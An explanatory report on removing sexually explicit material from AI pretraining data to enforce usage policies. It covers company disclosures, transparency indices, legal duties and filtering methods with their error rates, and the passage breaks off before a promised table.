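# Removing sexually explicit material from pretraining data to enforce usage policies

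## What does it mean to enforce a usage policy through training data?

Developers of AI models publish usage policies, which are rules on what people may use the models to produce. Many of these policies restrict sexually explicit material, meaning text or images that depict sexual acts or nudity in order to arouse. The term does not cover sex education, medicine or news about sex. One way to enforce this restriction is to find explicit items in the training data and delete them before training the model. The developer hopes that the model will then be unable to produce such material, or will at least rarely do so.

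OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), the safety document for its language model GPT-4, describes one case. To reduce "inappropriate erotic text content" in the training data, OpenAI used classifiers it had trained and a list of words to flag documents, then removed those flagged as very likely to contain such content. For the classifiers, the card cites *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an OpenAI moderation system that covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI had also filtered the training images for its image generator DALL-E 2.

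The three-sentence description leaves out most of what one would need to judge the filter. OpenAI does not give the number of documents removed, the error rates of the tools, or a definition of "inappropriate" that would separate the erotic text it deleted from any it kept. It also reports no test of the filter's effect, which would require a second model trained on the unfiltered data. The card's other results don't isolate that effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content is 82 percent lower than GPT-3.5's, but it credits all its measures together, and GPT-3.5 is a different model. The before-and-after examples compare an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version, and these differ in the training they received after the filtering. People who deliberately probed the early version could get graphic material out of it, including erotic content,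 so some ability survived the filter. The card does not give enough information to work out how much greater that ability would have been without the filter.

OpenAI's approach was fairly common. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists the usual methods of filtering toxic and explicit content and notes that few studies had examined how the filters affect the data or the models.

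### Where a developer can enforce a policy

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word in a pretraining corpus, a large body of text gathered mostly from the web. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Over a huge number of batches, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and genres, including pornography if the corpus contains any. The resulting base model can continue a text in a fitting way from its opening, but it has no rule about which texts it should refuse to continue. Image generators learn in a comparable way from captioned images.

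Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour. For GPT-4, OpenAI had human trainers write example answers and rank the model's outputs. It trained a second model to predict those rankings and used the predictions as a reward signal for further training. The company could teach the model to decline certain requests by instructing the trainers to reward refusals.

The developer can then publish the model's parameters or keep them on its own servers and let people send requests. A model with published parameters is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and train further.

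This sequence offers four points at which to enforce a usage policy. The developer can remove material from the training data, teach the model to refuse in post-training, block forbidden requests and outputs with filters around the running model, or act against users who break the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a filter for the voice version of GPT-4o, a later model. The company transcribes what the user says, runs a moderation classifier over the transcript and blocks the output if the request contains erotic language. OpenAI also warns users who repeatedly ask GPT-4 for forbidden content, temporarily suspends them, and in severe cases bans them.

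Developers usually combine these methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and supports it with tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. OpenAI came to regard filtering pretraining data as one extra layer and thought later layers had most of the effect. But someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account that can be suspended and can switch off any filter outside the model's parameters. Only the effects of pretraining and post-training remain, so removing material from the training data matters more for open-weight models than for a service like ChatGPT.

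### The terms for describing a filter

Five terms recur in any account of how well a filter works.

- A classifier is a model that scores a document or image for how likely it is to belong to a category.
- The threshold is the score above which the developer removes an item.
- Recall is the share of the targeted items that the filter catches.
- Precision is the share of the removed items that really belonged to the target.
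- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter removes by mistake.

Suppose a corpus holds a million pages, 10,000 of them explicit, and a filter removes 10,000 pages, of which 9,000 are explicit. Recall and precision are both 90 percent. The false positive rate is only about 0.1 percent, because the filter removes 1,000 of the 990,000 harmless pages. The model still trains on the 1,000 explicit pages the filter missed. A developer who reports only one of these figures can make the same filter look very good or make it look like it misses a lot.

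The choice of threshold changes how large the problem appears. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many language models have trained. They counted words from a list taken from adult websites rather than using a classifier for explicit text, but the threshold matters in the same way. Of the pages, 2.36 percent (roughly 138,000) contained at least one listed word, 1.36 percent contained three or more, and 0.73 percent (roughly 43,000) contained ten or more. Some of the pages counted only at the loosest threshold use a sexual word once for an ordinary reason, and a developer has to decide how many of those to lose in order to remove the explicit ones.

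### Complying with the law, removing an ability, lowering a tendency

People who talk about removing explicit content from training data may have any of three aims in mind, and each requires different evidence.

One reason to remove sexually explicit material is to obey the law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under the United States statute in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly possesses even one such image faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the image shows a child under twelve. The statute provides a narrow defence for a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The duty to remove CSAM applies regardless of the developer's usage policy. The developer would have to remove the images even if doing so made no difference to the model, and removal succeeds once the images are gone.

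Another aim is to remove an ability, so that the model cannot produce a kind of content even for somebody who tries hard to get it. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI also states this aim for CSAM, presenting the removal of such material as a step to keep the model from developing the capability. Whether this works is hard to establish, because the law that requires removal also prevents the obvious test. OpenAI points out that probing a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. Evidence about ability therefore comes mostly from lawful adult material, and it does not necessarily apply to CSAM.

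The remaining aim is to make the model less likely to produce explicit material when nobody has asked for it. Luccioni and Viviano warned that a model trained on even a small proportion of explicit pages might reproduce those pages' biases in response to an unlucky prompt, and that general-purpose models end up in chatbots and toys that children use.

A model's tendency to write sexually explicit text is how often it does so without being asked, which a researcher can measure by running many ordinary prompts and counting the explicit responses. For example, a novelist might ask a model to continue a romance from the moment two characters close a hotel room door, and the model might write a graphic sex scene that the novelist didn't request. A model's ability is whether it can write a competent scene when someone tries hard to get one. The novelist might ask for the scene outright, reword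 the request after each refusal, and finally train the model further on a handful of erotic stories.

A model trained to refuse may never write a sexually explicit scene in normal use and still be able to write one. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-4 card that further training can change behaviour, but the capabilities of the pretrained model "remain latent". Filtering the pretraining data might have the same limited result if it makes explicit continuations rare but the remaining pages still teach the model enough to produce them on request. It might also do more than refusal training, because users cannot draw out an ability that the model never formed. That possibility is the main attraction of the method, and it needs experiments to support it.

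How thorough the filter must be also depends on the aim. If the aim is to meet a legal duty, every image the filter misses matters. If it is to make the model less likely to produce explicit material, cutting the explicit share of the corpus by 90% could be enough. If it is to keep the model from being able to produce such material at all, the filter must leave fewer examples than the model needs to learn from, and a developer can't determine that number from the filter's recall.

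### Why sexual material was an early target

Sexual material was an early candidate for removal for several reasons, including how common it is on the web. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though. In one sample of Common Crawl, Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 4 to 6 percent of pages, depending on the detector, and sexual text on a smaller share by every count.

Ease of recognition probably mattered more. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built at Microsoft to detect five kinds of harmful web page. It did best overall on sexual pages, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88, compared with 0.59 and 0.44 on hate and violence. The labels in that test came from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, so the numbers measure agreement with another model. But when the researchers checked GPT-4o's own labels against 491 pages that two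 human experts had judged, it also did better on sexual pages, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87, compared with 0.73 and 0.61 on hate and violence. Much of the difficulty with hate came from news pages that quote hateful statements in order to report them, a problem that seldom arises with pornographic sites.

Developers could also use existing tools, because search engines had been screening out pornography for years. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch to filter the data for its 2021 language model Gopher. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) says that SafeSearch mainly catches pornographic content.

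Sexually explicit material is easy to identify on ordinary adult websites, but harder to identify in some other texts. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) examines Spanish-language reggaeton and trap lyrics, which can convey sexual meaning through slang, metaphor and double meanings without openly vulgar words. A word list is of little use on such lyrics.

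Finally, many usage policies restrict sexual material, so a developer who removes it can cite a rule that the removal helps enforce. OpenAI did so in 2023, when it gave erotic text as an example of content that violated its policies.

### A policy covers uses, and a filter covers documents

The weakness of this approach is that a usage policy covers how a model is used, while a pretraining filter can only sort documents. Enforcing the policy requires knowing who is using the model, for what, and with whose consent. OpenAI gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a work of fiction. Whether a love scene is acceptable also depends on context. A filter on the pretraining corpus is applied once, based only on the document, and the result holds for every later user and purpose.

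Careful definitions help to a degree. OpenAI's moderation category for sexual content, which *ProGuard* (2025) reproduces, covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness. Mendu and colleagues sort pages into safe, topical and toxic, so that a clinical page on sexual health counts as topical and stays in the corpus. Across their five kinds of harm, topical pages made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent of the web corpora and toxic pages 2.1 to 4.1 percent, so a crude filter could easily delete more useful text than harmful text. But these labels are based on the writer's purpose, so they cannot account for what someone will later use the model to do.

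The mismatch is even greater for images of real people. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. A photograph that its subject willingly published may look identical to one that a former partner leaked, so a classifier that scores only the image cannot tell them apart. A developer who uses such a classifier to keep NCII out of the corpus must also remove lawful nude images.

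Policies also change faster than models. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists three revisions between August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and the model's release the following March, though they were largely procedural. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reported in the magazine *Reason* that in May 2024 OpenAI was exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate contexts. By September 2026 it had postponed ChatGPT's planned adult mode without setting a new date and still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, CSAM and the exposure of minors to sexual content, but lists no general ban on sexual content for adults. A company can lift a refusal rule or loosen an output filter on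 a model it already runs, but if it has deleted erotic text from the corpus and later wants a model that writes it well, it has to train on such text.

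## What do developers say they remove, and what can outsiders check?

Developers say fairly clearly that they remove CSAM from training data, but they are much vaguer about lawful adult material. Outsiders can rarely check either claim.

### Company statements from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI named erotic text as something it deleted from GPT-4's data, but its recent documents are less specific. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports using classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content" in the image generator's training data. The only example it gives is sexual content involving a minor. The category may also include lawful pornography, but the card doesn't specify whether it does.

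OpenAI makes a similar distinction for GPT-6 Astra, a language model it released the same month. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the data in general as "filtered for quality and safety". Under a separate heading on illegal content, it lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Neither entry mentions lawful adult material, so readers cannot tell whether the model was trained on erotic fiction.

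Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image generators, has been the most specific. Its February 2026 post, *Capable, Open, and Safe*, reports filtering pretraining data for several categories of nude and pornographic material and, separately, for known CSAM, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works against online child abuse. The company says it removes lawful images too because a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. Its later documents are vaguer. *Training Data Disclosure*, revised in June, mentions only "harmful and illegal content". In August, the company used nearly the same words in the summary of FLUX 3's training data that European law requires, and referred readers to a separate policy for more.

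Google's statements are clearest about CSAM. Its model card for Gemma 3 (2025), a family of open-weight language models, describes CSAM filtering at several stages of data preparation. The card also mentions automated removal of certain personal information and other sensitive data, and filtering for quality and safety in line with company policy, but it does not name lawful adult material. Meta gave more detail about adult material in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes removing web domains known for adult content and counting obscene words to find adult sites missing from Meta's lists.

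Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's disclosure of where Claude 4's data came from: the public web, outside companies, paid contractors, users who opted in, and Anthropic itself. Readers can't determine from this list what the company deleted.

### Recent technical reports give less detail

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and groups methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight strategies.

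| Strategy | What the developer does | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on collections that researchers already trust | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drops pages that look too unlike Wikipedia and similar texts | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drops documents that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen, OLMo |
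| Rule-based | Drops text that contains listed words or breaks other fixed rules | T5, Falcon |
| URL blacklist | Drops everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Has people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Applies its own internal standards | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Only some of these strategies involve looking for sexual text. A developer can use a blacklist or a word list to target pornography specifically. A quality filter may drop the same pages because they don't resemble an encyclopedia, without anyone deciding to remove sexual content. Citing a safety policy is the least informative of the eight strategies. For Gemini, Google stated that it removed harmful content "based on our policies", so readers have to guess what the policies covered and how the company applied them.

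Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe how developers' filtering and disclosure have changed. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful content in their training data. Around 2021, after critics warned about training on unexamined web text, developers built filters and often published them. Researchers can still compare the filtered and unfiltered versions of C4, the corpus made for T5. More recent reports tend to cover filtering in a generic sentence or two, and developers seldom release the scripts or the results.

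That trend is more reliable than the survey's entries for individual models. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models whose reports mention no filtering, including Claude, Grok-2 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 is also listed, although OpenAI had described removing erotic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it, which overlooks the adult domains Meta removed. They searched the reports for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", but used no search term for sexual content.

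The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards companies up to 100 points for what they disclose, used to give a point for describing the filter that removes harmful data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has three indicators on data processing instead. They cover which methods a company uses to turn the data it acquires into training data, what each method is for, and how the company carries it out. A complete answer would cover a pornography filter if the company had one, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it has one.

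Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators are new and the set of companies changed. But of the nine companies scored in both years, seven received lower scores in 2025. The index identifies training data as a lasting weak point. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' weights, so being able to download a model doesn't guarantee that outsiders can find out what it was trained on.

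### Ten open-weight video generators

Removing explicit material from the training data matters most for open-weight models, but developers of open-weight video generators disclose very little about it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers had published about ten of these generators, each downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

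| Video generator | Filtering of sexual training data | Licence terms on NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence in the report | None |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | Two sections prohibit it |
| HunyuanVideo | No mention | One bullet point prohibits it |
| LTX-Video | No mention | None |
| SeedVR2 | No mention | None |
| CogVideoX | Unspecified procedure, disclosed by email | None |
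| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No mention | Two bullet points prohibit it |
| Stable Virtual Camera | No mention | Two sections prohibit it |
| Cosmos | No mention | One sentence prohibits it |
| Mochi 1 | No mention | None |

Only Wan's report mentions filtering sexual material, and for eight of the ten models the researchers found no statement of any kind. Five of those eight models have licences that forbid NCII, but their developers have published nothing on whether they prepared the data to support that rule.

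Alibaba states in its report on its Wan model that it scored all its training data for explicit content and filtered on that score. It does not give the threshold, define explicit content or say how much it removed, and it did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. They infer that the filter was not a strong safeguard, because people widely use Wan to make sexual videos. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since many of the videos may come from versions that users trained further on explicit material, and those would not show what the original model could do.

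A developer may have filtered its data even if it has published no statement saying so. The CogVideoX team, for example, told Kamachee and colleagues by email about a procedure it had not published. The researchers also searched only for English documents, and several of the developers work in other languages.

### Pledges and legal duties

In April 2024 the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published principles that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and others adopted. The companies agreed to remove CSAM from their training data and report it. They also agreed to address the risk of combining depictions of children with adult sexual content in training data for image, video and audio generators. This second commitment covers lawful material, but a company can meet it without removing all adult content, for example by excluding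 depictions of children from the same dataset.

In September 2024, the White House announced another pledge, under which Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI would remove nude images from training datasets when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model. This is the closest any of these companies has come to a joint promise about lawful adult images, but the qualification would let a company keep all such images.

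Both sets of commitments are voluntary. Anthropic maintains a public page, updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its commitments. OpenAI uses the language of the 2024 pledges on its child-safety page, where it promises to safeguard its datasets from "image-based sexual abuse". That term normally includes NCII of adults, but the removal OpenAI then describes covers only material involving children.

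The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has a section on removing content that is illegal under EU law, such as CSAM. The Commission calls removal measures "advisable" where the data is likely to contain such content, and it lets developers withhold trade secrets. The form has no question about lawful pornography, so a company can complete every field truthfully without disclosing whether its model trained on any. Anthropic may have done so in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

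The form's field for crawled domains could still reveal adult material. A developer that crawls the web has to list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content they supplied, and a large pornography site would show up there. OpenAI filled in this field for GPT-6 Astra with categories such as academic repositories, government resources and community sites. Even a full list would omit pages that came from Common Crawl, which OpenAI names as one of its sources, because the Commission treats it as a public dataset and has developers report it elsewhere on the form. Black Forest Labs reports in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it runs no crawlers and buys data under confidential agreements, so it has no domains to list.

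Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It will not check whether particular content was in the data. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for launching GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only brief descriptions of the training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and had found five summaries by January 12, 2026. Their tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it.

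AIAL grades the summaries for transparency and for usefulness. The French developer Pleias gets an A+ on both for some of its models. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark each get a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ on both. No Alibaba model appears on any of the tracker's lists. The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a high grade is not evidence that the company's filter works. Bria, an image-generation company with high grades, states that it trains only on commercially licensed datasets and that this "inherently prevents" illegal content from getting in, but the grades do not test that claim.

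California also has a disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe the sources or owners of their datasets and the types of data in them. A critic argued in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the law should let the public find out whether a model was trained on pornographic videos. In the critic's paraphrase, Anthropic answered that it trains on the internet and on data that people sell it.

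### What an outsider could verify

Someone who has the corpus can check the most. They can run their own classifier, choose the threshold and count what remains, as Luccioni and Viviano did with Common Crawl. They can also read a random sample of the pages that the classifier passed to estimate how many explicit ones it missed. They need the unfiltered version as well to find out what the developer deleted by mistake. Because the data was public, investigators were able to find CSAM in LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, as Kamachee and colleagues recount. Most researchers cannot lawfully look at such images, so they must rely on hashes and on organisations with permission to handle the material. The corpus alone doesn't show how the filter changed the model, since measuring that again requires a second model trained without the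 filter.

Someone who has only the weights can switch off the outer filters, run thousands of prompts, and train the model further to see how quickly it learns to produce explicit material. These tests show what the model can do but seldom why. If an image model draws no nudes, its training data may have contained none, or post-training may have taught it to avoid them. If it does draw them, the data filter may have missed some images, or the model may have generalised from related pictures. If a language model recited a long passage from an erotic novel exactly, that would be strong evidence that the passage was in the corpus. Failure to recite it proves little, because models do not memorise most of their training data.

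Outsiders can check more when they have the base model, or copies saved at different stages of training. Black Forest Labs gave such copies of its FLUX.2 models to Cinder, an outside testing firm, which tried to produce NCII and CSAM with roughly 3,800 prompts. Black Forest Labs reports that its post-training cut the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier copies. All of the copies were trained on the filtered data, so the comparison measures the effect of post-training but not the effect of the data filter.

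Someone without access to the training data or the model's weights can test only the finished service. OpenAI ran that kind of test on ChatGPT Images 2.5, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main version of the model, 89 percent of the sexual prompts were blocked, 10 percent produced a harmless picture and about 0.5 percent produced a forbidden one. Of the hate prompts, 12 percent were blocked and 88 percent produced a harmless picture. Some of the blocks happen before the request reaches the image generator, so the high block rate for sexual prompts doesn't establish whether the generator can draw explicit images easily or hardly at all. OpenAI could find out by running the same prompts with the blocks turned off, which its users can't do.

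## How is sexual text found in a web corpus?

A web corpus can hold billions of pages, too many for people to read, so developers look for sexual text automatically. The methods range from checking each page's address against a list, which takes the least computation, to running a large language model on the page's text, which takes the most. Developers usually start with the methods that need less computation, which leaves fewer pages for the rest.

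### Lists of web addresses

Many address filters start from the UT1 blocklist, which Fabrice Prigent maintains at a university in Toulouse. Schools use the list to control what pupils can open. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs add entries, updates come two or three times a week, and the adult section held about 3.7 million entries at the time.

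*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an unusually careful use of the UT1 blocklist. RefinedWeb is an English corpus of five trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Its developers took 4.6 million domains from UT1, nearly all of them adult sites, and tested them on 832 million pages. About 6 million pages matched, or 0.73 percent. Fewer than 100 of the domains were blocked by mistake, but each had thousands of pages, so together they made up a significant part of what the list removed. The developers found these mistakes by inspecting every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages, and they took several pop culture news sites and blogging platforms off the list.

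An address list usually removes whole websites, which is a problem with blogging platforms. One platform may host both cooking diaries and erotic stories, so the developer has to either remove both by listing the platform or keep both by leaving it off the list.

RefinedWeb also checks the words in a page's address to catch adult sites missing from the list. Some strings, such as "groupsex", block a page wherever they appear in the address, even inside a longer word. Words such as "porn" and "orgy" block a page only when they stand alone. Milder words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" block a page only if at least two of them appear. RefinedWeb avoids short strings like "ass", which would block addresses containing "massachusetts".

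They chose not to search page text for adult content because they were concerned that word lists remove legal and medical pages and that classifiers remove too much writing from minorities. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, also used an address blocklist to remove adult content from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb includes pages collected as far back as 2013, so a list kept current for today's schools may misjudge an old page if the site has since closed or changed owners.

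The developers of the open corpus described in *Dolma* (2024) excluded 26,123 subreddits (Reddit forums on one subject) that were banned or devoted to adult material. The list includes any subreddit with more than 10 percent of its posts tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work), so up to nine in ten posts in an excluded subreddit may be untagged. The developers also dropped posts that users had marked "over 18" when posting them. Such labels are easy to filter by, but most of the web doesn't have them.

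### Word lists

A word-list filter checks the text of each page, so it can find explicit pages on ordinary websites. The best-known example is C4's filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that it drops any page containing even one entry from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The whole page is removed, regardless of its length or what the word means in context.

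Removing every document that contains a listed word produces many false alarms. A long medical article is removed even if it uses one such word once. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that in one set of historical newspapers the word "bitch" appeared often and always referred to a female dog or other animal. The rule also disproportionately removes writing by and about some groups of people. A softer rule removes a document only if the proportion of suspect words is high. The multilingual corpus ROOTS was filtered this way, using words typical of pornographic spam. This rule would keep the medical article, but also a long novel with a few explicit scenes.

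Word lists also miss some material, though it is hard to say how much. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), researchers searched C4 for toxic language using a list of offensive terms, which flagged 0.01 percent of pages, and a classifier, which flagged 5.75 percent. The list's low figure is unsurprising because C4 had already been filtered by word list. The difference may reflect subtler language that word lists cannot catch, but it doesn't show how much sexual text they miss, because both methods looked for toxic language in general.

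Much of the difference could also be classifier error. The researchers scored each sentence separately and counted a page as toxic if any sentence was. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 500 would flag about 6 percent of harmless pages that are 30 sentences long, more than the 5.75 percent reported.

### Small classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples which words and combinations of words tend to appear in the target category. Dolma's developers trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for "NSFW" content, on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a public collection of online comments. They used fastText, a library for simple classifiers that are fast enough to run over trillions of tokens on ordinary processors.

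These classifiers scored single sentences, though filtering can use units as small as a token. The developers removed each sentence that scored above the threshold and kept the rest of the page. Removing sentences preserves most of a mixed page, but it can leave gaps in a story, so that two characters kiss in one sentence and get dressed in the next. It also misses sentences that are explicit only in context, such as "She told him not to stop," which could describe sex or a driving lesson.

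The developers compared two thresholds for the content filters, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text at 0.4 and 29.1 to 34.9 percent at 0.0004. The lower threshold was meant to catch anything even slightly suspect, so its removal rate doesn't measure how much of the web is hateful or pornographic. The developers chose 0.4 because they needed to keep more of the text, even though the lower threshold generally gave better benchmark results.

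Classifiers work best on text that resembles their training examples. *Toxicity of the Commons* tested an existing toxicity classifier on public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The classifier tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". A classifier trained on online comments would probably also do poorly on erotic fiction, since an erotic story may contain no insults and few obscenities.

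### Labels from a large language model

A large language model can follow a written definition, so a developer can instruct it to keep a clinic's advice on contraception and reject a pornographic story, but labelling a whole corpus this way takes a lot of computing time. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Meta's Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Celadon, a small classifier trained on Llama's labels, took five minutes. At those speeds, a billion passages would need about 34,000 processor-hours with Llama and about 830 with Celadon.

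Training a small model to reproduce a large model's labels is called distillation. Penedo and colleagues used it to find educational pages. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score 460,000 pages, trained a small classifier on the scores, and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000 H100 hours. The same approach works for sexual text if the large model gets a suitable definition.

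The small model learns whatever definition the large one was given. Celadon scores passages for violence and four kinds of discrimination but not for sexually explicit content, so a lawful erotic story could score zero on all five. A developer who reports filtering for "toxicity" may therefore not have looked for pornography.

The small model also learns the large one's mistakes, some of which are odd. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had several models score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A Llama model gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, for supposed self-harm and radiation exposure. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for supposed illegal activity. The team took its reference scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Its final filter used the higher of the scores from a larger Qwen model and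 a distilled classifier, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

### HarmFormer

HarmFormer, the Microsoft classifier that Mendu and colleagues built by distillation, has a separate category for sexual content. For each of five kinds of harm, it labels a page safe, topical (about the subject but not promoting harm) or toxic. Topical sexual pages include clinical resources, artistic nudity in a cultural context and education about consent.

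The toxic label is less clearly defined. Its definition lists graphic sexual exploitation, the normalising of non-consensual acts and commercialised underage content, but its example is a general pornography site. The label therefore mixes lawful pornography with material that may be illegal, and the results do not separate the two. It also covers text that is not explicit but subtler, such as racy descriptions that sexualise people, which made up 52 percent of the toxic sexual pages in C4 and FineWeb.

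The labels came from GPT-4o. Mendu and colleagues wrote a prompt with detailed guidelines and worked examples, then checked it against 491 pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o did well on toxic sexual pages, with a recall of 0.87, but the set contained only 41 of them. It correctly identified about 36, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.95. The researchers also say they revised the prompt to improve its results on this evaluation set, so the reported figures may be slightly too high.

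The prompt did not transfer well to other models. Using it, GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic pages across all five harms, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55 percent, and the smaller Gemma 2 found 23 percent. A developer who runs the prompt on a cheaper model could end up with a much weaker filter.

GPT-4o then labelled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Most were safe, so the researchers discarded many of those and kept 258,000 pages. They report using 253,000 for training and 14,000 each for development and testing, which adds up to more than they kept. The classifier is small, with 149 million parameters, and takes in up to 1,024 tokens at a time, or perhaps 750 words.

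HarmFormer's precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.88 on sexual pages measure its agreement with GPT-4o, so any mistake it copied from GPT-4o counted as correct. Discarding safe pages also made toxic pages much more common in this test set than on the real web, and a filter's precision falls when its target is rarer.

HarmFormer's precision across all harms fell from 0.88 on its own test pages to 0.64 on a public set of short texts that OpenAI had labelled for its moderation research. Its recall was about the same, at 0.84.

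### How much sexual text do web corpora contain?

The three million labelled pages also provide an estimate of how common sexual text is.

| Corpus | Filter for adult content | Toxic sexual pages | Topical sexual pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | None | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| C4 | Word list | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | Address blocklist | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Penedo and colleagues describe using a blocklist of web addresses to filter adult content from FineWeb, and they do not include the bad-words list among the C4 rules they adopted. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters, which doesn't fit this description of FineWeb.

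It may not fully explain C4 either, because both corpora also went through quality filters, which can remove sexual text too. Luccioni and Viviano sorted Common Crawl pages into three equal groups by how closely their language resembled Wikipedia's. Ten or more sexual terms appeared in 1.98 percent of pages in the group least like Wikipedia, compared with 0.08 percent in the group most like it.

The table also suggests that address lists miss many sexual pages. RefinedWeb's blocklist matched 0.73 percent of pages. If toxic sexual pages make up 2.2 percent of the web, the list could have caught at most a third of them, and fewer in practice, since some of its matches were harmless. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

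All these figures are shares of pages. A page of pornographic video titles has far fewer words than a chapter of an erotic novel, so the share of tokens could be quite different.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a corpus has one billion pages, of which 20 million (2 percent) are explicit. The filter has HarmFormer's published recall of 0.88 and an assumed false positive rate of 0.5 percent.

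The filter catches 17.6 million explicit pages and misses 2.4 million. It also removes 4.9 million of the 980 million harmless pages, or 0.5 percent. About 78 percent of the 22.5 million removed pages are explicit, compared with about 0.25 percent of the 977.5 million that remain.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle column of this table shows the filter just described, and the other two show what a higher and a lower threshold might do.

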